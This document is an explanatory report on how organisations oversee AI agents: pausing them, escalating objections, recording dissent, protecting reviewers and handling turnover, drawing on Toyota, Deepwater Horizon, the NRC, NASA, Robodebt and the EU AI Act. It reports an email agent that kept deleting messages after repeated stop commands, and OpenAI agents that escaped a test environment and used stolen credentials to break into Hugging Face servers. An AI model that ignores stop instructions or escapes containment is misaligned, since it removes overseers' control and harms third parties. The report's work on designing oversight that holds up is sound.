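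Toyota's assembly lines combine the two rules. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if the leader hasn't dealt with the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. The leader has to act to keep the line moving, so a slow or absent leader can't overrule the worker by doing nothing. An agent should pause immediately, because it can take many actions while a leader walks over. Otherwise the same principle applies. Anyone can pause the agent, and a named person has to make a decision before it continues.

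A formal right to stop work may make no difference when stopping is expensive and a crew is under pressure to finish. Oil companies commonly tell all workers, including contractors, that they may halt a job they consider unsafe. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this right in 2010. The well was behind schedule and over budget, and after a pressure test gave abnormal results, the crew discussed them and went ahead. The blowout that followed killed 11 people. Cost may not be the only reason they continued, because some of the crew seem to have accepted a mistaken explanation of the readings and would have seen no reason to stop. One disaster also doesn't show how often workers hold back.

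Companies that use agents can reduce this pressure fairly easily. They could extend a task's deadline automatically whenever a reviewer pauses it, or charge the cost of pauses to a central budget instead of the manager's. A cap on the number of pauses would increase the pressure, for the same reason as Virginia's limit on overrides. If one reviewer pauses agents unusually often, it would be better to look at a sample of those pauses than to cap them.

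### Testing the stop control

The authority to stop an agent also depends on a control that works. Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent deleted her email, had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until she told it to. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that the software condensed earlier parts of the conversation to save space (compaction), and her instruction was lost.

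At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 (OpenClaw is the software's name). The agent kept running commands to delete messages. According to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but one command in Yue's screenshot spared recent messages and those on a list to keep.

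Yue's stop messages were part of the conversation, so they could work only if the agent read them and complied. A stop control shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Bengio and colleagues recommend building it outside the agent's reasoning process, where the agent can't tamper with it. They also want whoever controls the computing environment to be able to reverse the agent's effects, since halting an agent doesn't restore what it has deleted.

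Yue had in effect run a test, but on an inbox too small to reveal the fault. A better test would give the agent a harmless job of realistic size, such as deleting thousands of dummy files, and ask the most junior reviewer to stop it from whatever device they would have with them. The testers should measure the time from the reviewer's first attempt to the agent's last action. An agent that acts every two seconds would take another 90 actions during a three-minute delay. They should also check for queued commands, other agents it has started, and scheduled jobs that might restart it. Software updates can change any of these, so one successful test doesn't guarantee that the reviewer could stop the agent later.

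### Words for challenging a senior colleague

Explaining a pause to someone who wanted the work finished may be harder for a reviewer than pausing the agent. Junior staff in this situation often hint at a problem instead of objecting. Some hospitals teach them three phrases of increasing force: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". The whole team learns that the third phrase means they should stop and listen.

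Under the two-challenge rule, which medicine borrowed from aviation, a person who gets no adequate answer to a concern raises it again. If the second attempt also fails, they take stronger action. In a hospital, this usually means going to someone more senior. In a cockpit, it can mean taking the controls, because a captain who ignores two challenges may be incapacitated.

Scripts like these probably help by turning a hint into a clear objection and by making the objection less personal, since a colleague who knows the rule can see that the speaker is following it.

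Training's effect on behaviour is less certain, as simulation trials with anaesthetists have had mixed results. Trainees challenged senior doctors more often after learning the two-challenge rule, but a workshop for experienced anaesthetists made little difference. Even the better result comes from a simulation, in which the senior doctor is playing a part and won't be writing the trainee's reference. Airlines have given similar training for decades, but that hasn't settled the question either.

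Training the people whom reviewers challenge may be as important as training the reviewers. A manager who replies "we retired that database on Tuesday, here is the ticket" has answered the concern with something the reviewer can check. If the reply is "just approve it", the concern is still unanswered, and under the two-challenge rule the reviewer should repeat it. An agent could finish the job between the first challenge and the second, so the rule should be changed to have the reviewer pause the agent before saying anything.

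### Senior sign-off and the Amazon reports

A company could instead bring in a senior person from the start. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, several news outlets reported that Amazon was doing this for code written with AI. Fortune (2026) described an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied the reports, and a second Fortune article (2026) included the company's statement that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers.

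The two sides also disagree about the cause of the outages. According to Financial Times reporting recounted in Fortune, an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause was a user error whose effects its systems should have contained. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

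The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that engineers working on the affected systems needed additional approvals and had to document their changes. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the approvals applied only to certain systems, regardless of which tools the engineers used. Amazon may have considered senior sign-off for AI-assisted code, but the reports don't establish that it ever required it.

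The idea is still worth considering because a senior engineer is more likely to know that a wiki page is out of date, or that a harmless-looking change will affect the checkout. They can also object fairly easily, because they are judging a junior colleague's work. But a problem that the junior engineer notices after the sign-off is harder to report, because it means telling a senior colleague that they approved a mistake. Some junior engineers may also check less carefully because they know someone more experienced will look.

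Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 AI-assisted changes are faulty. Senior engineers catch 60 of them at sign-off, and junior engineers later report eight of the other 40. If colleagues of equal rank did the checking, they might catch only 50, but the junior engineers might feel free to report 25 of the remaining 50. The total caught would then be 75 with peer review and 68 with senior sign-off. Senior sign-off would do better if junior engineers reported more than 15 of the 40 faults that senior engineers missed. How senior engineers react when someone questions a change they have approved therefore matters a great deal.

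The Stack quotes Amazon as having introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an earlier incident in its cloud business, but notes that the company didn't specify who counted as a peer. Another option is to keep the senior engineer involved and have the junior one write down any doubts first. That preserves the junior engineer's independent view and gives the senior engineer something specific to check.

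### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make parts of an escalation path compulsory, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The classification depends on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that pays suppliers or tidies databases probably wouldn't.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent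 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when people follow the instructions for use, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

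Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly gives an individual reviewer the right to stop a system without permission, and the duty to suspend falls on the organisation. Someone who has to ask a manager before pressing the stop button arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, but an employer might reply that the manager is the person assigned to oversee the system. A junior reviewer's written objection could still matter legally, because it would make it harder for the employer to argue that it had no reason to suspect a risk. Huang adds that Article 14 doesn't specify the level at which people must exercise oversight, so a company might try to comply by checking individual commands without anyone considering their combined effect.

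These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them without changing the text of either article. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. But if it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

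### Ten minutes and a customer database

In the database case, suppose the company lets every reviewer pause an agent. It names the owner of the customer data as the first decider and the database engineer on call as the second, and gives each five minutes. The manager wants the deletion finished by 18:00 because the company will otherwise pay £2,000 for another month of storage. Losing a database that is still in use would cost about £400,000, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the database is in use is above 0.5% (£2,000 ÷ £400,000).

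The request arrives at 17:50. The agent describes the database as an old copy, but the reviewer sees that something wrote to it at 16:12. The write could have come from a routine maintenance job. At 17:51 the reviewer pauses the agent, which blocks all its changes, not just this one. The software saves the pending command, the agent's log and a list of recent connections to the database.

At 17:52 the reviewer writes to the data's owner and copies the manager: "I'm concerned that this database is still in use, because something wrote to it at 16:12. Please keep it until we know what that was." The manager replies at 17:54 that it is the old copy and that the team needs to finish by six. This repeats the agent's description and doesn't explain the 16:12 entry, so the reviewer writes again: "I'm uncomfortable approving this while we can't explain that entry. This is a safety issue, so I'm leaving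 it paused for the owner to decide." The manager tries to approve the request, but the software blocks the approval because the manager isn't on the list.

The owner hasn't answered by 17:57, so the request goes to the engineer. At 18:00 the deadline passes and the database is still there. The engineer asks for more time at 18:01 and finds at 18:05 that the billing system uses the database. The engineer cancels the deletion, lets the agent continue with its other work and records that only the data's owner may approve a new request to delete the database.

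If the entry had come from a maintenance job, the engineer would have approved the deletion and the company would have spent £2,000 for nothing. Pausing would still have been the right decision, given what the reviewer knew at 17:51. If the engineer hadn't answered either, the agent would have stayed paused overnight. But if the company had required the manager's agreement to pause the deletion, it would have gone ahead after the manager's reply at 17:54, and the billing system would have lost its data.

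## Recording objections, answering them and protecting the people who raise them

The engineer who cancelled the database deletion at 18:05 settled only that request. If another agent proposes the same deletion next month, or the manager complains that the reviewer delayed the work for no reason, people will have to rely on what someone wrote down at the time.

### What an objection record should hold

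A useful record has seven entries. In the database case they would read as follows.

| Entry | Database case | What it helps with later |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete the customer database, requested at 17:50 | Recognising the same request if it comes back |
| What the reviewer saw | The agent's description ("old copy") and a write at 16:12 | Judging the objection on the evidence available then |
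| The objection, in the reviewer's own words | "I'm concerned that this database is still in use, because something wrote to it at 16:12" | Seeing what would have settled the doubt |
| Who decided | The database engineer on call, after the owner didn't answer | Checking that the decider had no stake in the deadline |
| Reason | The billing system uses the database | Correcting the agent's information |
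| Time taken | 14 minutes from pause to decision | Planning cover for the next case |
| Outcome | Deletion cancelled, database still in use a month later | Learning whether the decision was right |

Software can fill in the action and the times. It should also save the request exactly as the reviewer saw it, because a screen showing live data will look different a week later. Without that copy, anyone who later judges the objection will know that the billing system used the database, may not realize that the reviewer didn't know this, and may think the decision was easier than it was.

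The reviewer's own sentence is enough for the record. A manager's summary, such as "reviewer unsure", would omit the write at 16:12, which gave the engineer something to check. Extra work for every objection discourages people from objecting, so whoever decides the case should write the longer explanation, and a person who overrules an objection should do most of the paperwork.

Someone has to return to the record weeks later to fill in the outcome. A company that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent, so "unknown" has to be an acceptable entry.

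### Doubts that an approval log leaves out

In a log of final decisions, a payment that nobody questioned looks the same as one that a clerk questioned but approved after a call from the finance director. In an invented example, an agent requests 1,000 payments in three months. Clerks reject 10 and approve 990, eight of which turn out to be wrong. The log doesn't show whether a clerk questioned any of those eight.

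| | Approved payments | Wrong payments | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody raised a doubt | 950 | 2 | 0.2% |
| A clerk raised a doubt, then dropped it | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All approved payments | 990 | 8 | 0.8% |

The clerks spotted six of the eight bad payments, but something changed their minds. An approval log contains only the bottom row, so a manager who reads it will conclude that they missed all eight and may send them on a fraud course. The company would do better to look at who answered the clerks' doubts and how. The full record is also fair to the people who overruled the clerks, since 34 of the 40 payments were fine.

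The record should include the reason a clerk dropped a doubt. Otherwise, an approval from a clerk who phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account looks the same as one from a clerk who gave up waiting for a reply and left the doubt unresolved.

Recording every passing doubt may stop colleagues from thinking aloud, and managers could use named records for the kind of monitoring that made staff in Allegheny County wary of overriding their risk tool. One compromise is to show names only to the people who have to answer the objections and give managers the totals, without setting a target for the number of objections.

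### The unanswered feedback field

Allegheny's tool also provides indirect evidence of what happens when an organisation collects objections but rarely answers them. The text field in which staff explained their overrides also sent feedback to the people who maintained the tool. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they rarely received a useful reply. One supervisor usually got no sign that anyone had read the comments. Others described replies as dismissive or even hostile, and one person summed them up as "we are told why we're wrong". Staff also said they now discussed the tool critically with one another less often, so the discouragement seems to have spread beyond written feedback.

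One supervisor ran the scoring tool several times on the same case and saw the score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. A call screener described a high score that seemed to come from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Both observations deserved a proper check, because a data fault had once distorted the county's scores without anyone noticing.

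Staff were sometimes mistaken too. Many believed that adding people to a report raised the score, but in the model a larger number of children lowers it. The maintainers may therefore have been right to defend some scores. Even then, objectors learn nothing from being told "the score is correct". A reply such as "we checked, and the score is high because of the father's record, which we can't remove automatically" would help them recognize when to distrust the next score. The county deliberately gave staff little information about the model to stop them manipulating its inputs, which probably made helpful replies harder to write.

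The county did act on one complaint. Staff had wanted the score to reflect what callers alleged, and in 2018 the tool began to account for broad types of allegation. When the researchers visited about three years later, several staff still thought that allegations had little or no effect on the score. Some may have joined after the change. Because these staff didn't know about the change, it couldn't show them that objecting can work.

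An objection to an agent's action often requires two decisions. Someone must decide within minutes whether the action goes ahead. The company must also decide whether the agent should be allowed to propose such actions at all, which may take weeks and involve people who never saw the original request. If the company makes only the first decision, reviewers will keep raising the same objection until they tire of it.

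### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Employees and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, can file a "differing professional opinion", a written disagreement with a position the agency has already adopted. This procedure provides indirect evidence about objections to AI agents, because the experts who use it are disagreeing with colleagues, not software.

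The agency's directive, NRC (2023), requires the objector to describe the existing position, explain the disagreement, say what could happen if the agency doesn't change course, and propose alternatives. The objector also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

| Step | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| The programme manager screens the submission | 10 |
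| The manager tries to settle it informally | 10 |
| The agency appoints a panel | 10 |
| The panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| A senior official decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

That is 27 weeks. An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal, and the goal is to decide the appeal within another 77 business days, so a case could take about 45 weeks even if everyone met the goals.

Several of the rules limit the influence of rank. The panel normally has three members, one of them from a list that the objector may supply, and none of them should have authority over the objector. Before investigating, the panel agrees a summary of the issues with the objector, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question. The objector's possible motives and qualifications should not affect the review. The senior official doesn't have to follow the panel but must explain the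 decision in enough detail for an outsider to understand it. Objectors who lose still have to carry out the work they disagreed with. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and posts closed cases on an internal website, so staff can see what happened to earlier objections.

The weak point is the stage before any of these protections apply, when objectors normally have to talk to their supervisor or other managers. These talks have no time limit and need no written record. If a supervisor talks a junior employee out of a concern at that stage, no record of the concern remains, just as the clerks' dropped doubts never reach an approval log. The directive does let people skip the talks in extenuating circumstances, and an employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file on their behalf.

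The NRC now aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrence, its separate procedure for objections to draft positions, used to take 59 business days and now has a target of 11 to 15. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that the old process was slow and that many of the issues had little bearing on safety. Staff who handle a case now work on nothing else until they finish, and a new screening tool ranks objections by their significance to safety.

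Two trials of the new process took 7.5 business days on average, but both involved drafts and neither measured the quality of the answers. The screening is also a risk, because an objector may be complaining that the agency underestimates how much an issue matters. If the people doing the ranking share the agency's view, they will give that objection the least attention. A company that sorts objections to its agents this way could have someone outside the responsible department re-examine a sample of the lowest-ranked objections.

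A reviewer of agents can use the procedure for questions such as whether the payments agent should be able to change suppliers' bank details, but not for deciding whether to release one payment this afternoon.

### Retaliation at the NRC

NRC staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. Informal discussion may settle most disagreements first. Staff may also fear the consequences of using the procedures, and the agency's own surveys give some support to that explanation.

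Government Executive (2014) reported that 25% of NRC staff who had filed a formal objection said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The NRC's inspector general had also substantiated several claims that people received poor performance reviews after objecting. Staff file few objections each year, so these percentages may be based on a small number of people.

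In a broader 2015 survey of staff, 68% felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports these figures and says there appeared to have been about five reports of reprisal in three years. The article was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that is often critical of the agency. The 20% figure is compatible with so few reports because hundreds of people can hear about one incident, and someone who fears reprisal may not report it.

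The NRC's internal study, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled" workplace, though the perception of reprisal might stop people from raising concerns. Lochbaum replied that the agency's own definition of a chilled workplace requires only that more than one person perceives a risk, and the survey plainly meets that test. Neither side can say how often managers actually punished anyone. The study gives the example of an employee who wrongly links a cancelled training course to an earlier objection. Colleagues who hear that story may keep quiet even though nobody retaliated.

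A company can reduce both real and imagined retaliation. It could have someone outside the department compare an objector's appraisals before and after the objection. It could also give written reasons for any decision that affects the objector's job in the following year. This would also protect honest managers, because they could show, for example, that a training course was cancelled because of a budget cut.

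### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA's process gives more of the work to the two people who disagree. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Specialists in engineering, safety and health, called technical authorities, guide the case through the process. If one level of management doesn't resolve the case, it can move up, eventually to the head of the agency.

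NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of slides, describes a joint memo in which the two sides define the issue, list the facts they agree on, and give each side's position with its reasons, likely effects and recommendation. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice of it. NASA renamed and updated the process in August 2020 (NASA, 2023), so the details may have changed.

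The list of agreed facts is well worth copying, even if it is very short. In the database case, the reviewer and the manager could have agreed in one line that something wrote to the database at 16:12, which would have shown that they disagreed only about what had written to it. Notifying a second level also makes it harder for a manager to ignore an objection. But a joint memo requires the person whose decision is in dispute to cooperate, and that person may be senior and busy. The reviewer should be able to send the memo alone if the other side hasn't contributed within a day or so.

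NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges past tragedies in which people held technically sound views that decision-makers never heard. It is harder to establish whether NASA's formal dissent process has prevented any since. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels across US agencies by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found few public examples of a channel changing a policy or prompting a serious rethink, though some successes may be confidential. The review also distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. Allegheny's feedback field, at best, only informed leaders.

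### Three warnings and where they stopped

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed executives and company lawyers. Miller wrote that the test cars were routinely having accidents that damaged them and that some of the safety drivers supervising them had not been properly vetted or trained. Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The Information, a technology news site, revealed the email that December.

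Miller noticed a problem and described it plainly in an email to people who could have halted the tests, but nobody acted in time. The email was about the general state of the programme, although in hindsight it reads almost like a prediction. Five days is not long to investigate, but the executives could have paused the cars while they looked into it, which would have done little harm if Miller had turned out to be wrong.

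Hindsight matters much less in the case of Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing while on benefits appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income. The software pursued debts with little human checking, so it is a closer comparison to an AI agent than most tools that make recommendations, although it wasn't an agent itself.

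In 2023, the Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Staff who handled the debts also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, explained to senior managers in early 2017 why the figures were wrong, but averaging continued until late 2019. The objections reached senior officials who had a scheme to defend, and went no further. Unlike Miller's warning, they didn't depend on a forecast. The arithmetic was already wrong when Taylor described it, and anyone could have checked it with a single payslip.

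The third case involved a chatbot user rather than an agent's actions, but it shows how a company handled its reviewers' warnings. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described gun violence scenarios over several days. *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, an article in The Decoder citing the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some urged senior management to contact the police. The company banned the account but made no report. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the Canadian police.

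According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI said that it refers users to the police only when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. The employees' warning therefore led to a decision, which the company made by applying its rule. Some of the employees may have thought the rule itself too strict. If so, telling them that the case fell short of the threshold wouldn't have addressed their objection.

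Who made the decision is now in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for not notifying the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). A record made in June 2025 of who decided, on what evidence and why would help settle the dispute.

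The decision looked harder at the time than it may in hindsight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers recommend a police report for 500 accounts a year and that one belongs to a future attacker. Following every recommendation would also send the police to 499 people who would never have hurt anyone. A report might not have prevented this attack either, since the police already knew the suspect from earlier calls about mental health. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how the company handled similar accounts whose owners hurt no one.

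### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Objectors also watch what happens to colleagues who have spoken up. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during an investigation of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disclosed in July that the agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes the background.

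OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

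The researchers give a different account in posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach'* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason, but only verbally and without details, and that talking to METR was the job. Korbak had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and believed that these warnings were the real reason for the firing. Balesni said that OpenAI complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

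Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone can break an information policy while raising a genuine concern, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. OpenAI said in its statement that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, but didn't name them.

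The effect on remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. Wang wrote that the message to colleagues was that they could be next "without being told why". An employee who doesn't know what was prohibited may avoid outside investigators altogether, even on matters the company would have been happy for them to discuss. OpenAI can reasonably keep the details from the public, but that is no reason to withhold them from the person it dismisses. If Korbak's account is accurate, a written explanation would have let the three contest specific claims. OpenAI could also have told staff what they may share with an assessor, and who can authorise exceptions, without discussing the individuals.

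### Whom the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some employees who raise safety concerns. They must work for a "frontier developer", a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their job must be to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate.

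The three OpenAI researchers may well have held jobs that the law covers. Concerns they raised with managers could qualify for protection if they met the danger test, but a private evaluator such as METR isn't on the law's list of recipients. If OpenAI objected to what they told METR, the law may not help them much.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers far more people, including employees, contractors, trainees and former staff in companies and public bodies. It protects them when they report breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as data protection, consumer protection and product safety, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. But most duties for high-risk systems, including the deployer's duty to give reviewers enough authority, don't apply until December 2027 at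 the earliest, so until then an employer that neglects them isn't breaking the Act.

A payments clerk does very different work from the people SB 53 is meant to protect. The table below compares how the two sets of rules would probably treat a reviewer at a company that uses agents and a safety researcher at a developer.

| Situation | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher at a frontier developer reports a catastrophic risk to the authorities | Protected | Protected if the report concerns a breach of EU law in a covered area |
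| A reviewer at a company using an agent reports that it is unlawfully exposing customers' data | Not covered, though California's general whistleblower law may apply | Protected |
| The same reviewer objects that a payment looks mistaken | Not covered | Generally not covered |

The last row describes most of the objections that reviewers will make. A mistaken payment usually harms only the company and breaks no law, so a reviewer who loses a promotion for questioning too many payments has little protection under either set of rules. That reviewer must rely on ordinary employment law and whatever the employer has promised.

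For these everyday cases, an employer could borrow two deadlines from the EU whistleblower rules. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal channel for whistleblowers, acknowledge each report within seven days and tell the person what they have done about it within three months of that acknowledgement. Those deadlines would have helped Allegheny's staff, who often heard nothing.

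## Reviewer turnover, handovers and training

If a reviewer waits three months for an answer to an objection, they may have left by the time it comes. Whoever takes over the queue will then review the same agent without knowing what worried their predecessor.

Turnover could reduce objections in other ways. Newcomers haven't worked with the people they need to challenge and may have little standing with them. If they joined after the agent was introduced, they have never done its work by hand. But newcomers haven't got used to the agent's odd behavior. Some researchers also recommend rotating reviewers to prevent fatigue. The evidence on all of this is indirect. It comes from child-protection offices, cockpits and hospitals, and none of the studies compared how often people objected before and after colleagues left.

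### How a team forgets a fault

Suppose the payments agent, on rare occasions, picks the wrong bank account when an invoice lists two. A clerk who has seen this fault will look for a second account, but two years may pass before it happens again. If a share t of clerks leaves each year, the chance that a particular clerk has gone by then is 1 − (1 − t)². If all four clerks on the team knew about the fault, the chance that all of them have gone is that figure to the fourth power.

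| Share of clerks leaving each year | Chance that nobody remembers, if one clerk knew | Chance that nobody remembers, if all four knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 2% |
| 50% | 75% | 32% |
| 70% | 91% | 69% |

Telling colleagues about a fault is nearly enough to preserve the knowledge when turnover is low, but a team with high turnover needs a written list of past failures that new clerks read. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that people leave independently. Several may leave at once, for example after a pay freeze.

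### Staff who never worked without the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether people hired after Allegheny County introduced its risk tool would cope with wrong scores as well as earlier staff had. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* with 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, leaving out those in which staff had no discretion. They sorted the county's 76 call screeners by experience. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after. Junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. They classed everyone else as temporary, because the county hires extra help throughout the year.

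| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Referrals | 11,680 | 9,803 | 7,253 |
| Rise in the chance of an investigation for each extra point of score | 0.78 points | 1.09 points | 0.71 points |
| Rise in the chance of an investigation when the displayed score was too low | 13.8 points | 14.8 points | 14.0 points |

The last two rows are in percentage points and come from regressions that hold constant the month, the supervisor and the recorded details of the referral, such as the allegations and the children's ages. The last row covers only the 12,981 referrals up to July 2018 that had both a displayed and a corrected score and weren't labelled "mandatory".

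Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones. Among otherwise similar referrals, the chance of an investigation rose by about 21 percentage points from a score of 1 to a score of 20 for junior screeners, and by about 15 for senior ones. The difference is modest but statistically significant. However, temporary screeners followed the score no more closely than senior ones, which doesn't fit the idea that inexperience leads to deference. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may have used the tool too rarely to start relying on it, but they couldn't test this.

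Junior screeners also sent fewer referrals for investigation at every score. Their chance of doing so differed from a senior screener's by

junior − senior = −0.0995 + 0.0031 × score

This gives a gap of about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and 4 points at a score of 20. At the senior screeners' average score of 13.3, the gap is 5.8 points. If they had all left and their replacements had decided as the junior screeners did, there would have been about 680 fewer investigations over the three years. Turnover could change a lot of decisions even if newcomers defer only slightly more to the system. It's unclear whether those changes would be for the better, because Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children had come to harm and so couldn't judge the quality of anyone's decisions.

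De-Arteaga and colleagues' results on wrong scores are fairly encouraging. All three groups were about 14 percentage points more likely to send a referral for investigation when its displayed score was too low than when it was correct. The differences between the groups were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.91), so the study found no evidence that experience helped staff compensate for the tool's mistakes. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points. Experience may matter more when an agent's reviewer has no independent records to check.

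One comparison hints that experience helped screeners persuade supervisors to waive the "mandatory" label. When a senior screener handled a labelled referral whose score was too high, the chance of an investigation was 5 percentage points lower than for a correctly scored one. There was no such drop for junior and temporary screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners may be better at presenting the case against investigating. But the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), and there were only 1,494 labelled referrals.

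The study compared levels of experience and didn't measure turnover. Senior screeners had learned the job without the tool, but they had also been there longer, and the data can't separate the effects of the two. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, though the groups' average scores were almost the same. The study also counted anyone hired after the launch who left before reaching 300 referrals as temporary. The junior group therefore excludes people who left early, who are common when turnover is high.

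### Turnover in child welfare, and a tool whose influence faded

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) lists high staff turnover, heavy workloads and scarce resources among the pressures that lead child welfare agencies to adopt algorithms. If so, the agencies most likely to install a tool are also likely to lose the staff who remember working without it. In Allegheny, 16 of the 27 regular screeners had started in the three and a half years after the tool launched. Some of their jobs may have been new, so this isn't a turnover rate. Cheng and Chouldechova also cite earlier research associating caseworker turnover with more placement moves for children.

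A tool's influence can also change while it is in use. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar risk score in December 2021. Teams of up to four people met to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a technical limitation, the software could display the score only at morning meetings, so the researchers used afternoon meetings as a comparison. Their data covered about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, with one record for each child named in each report.

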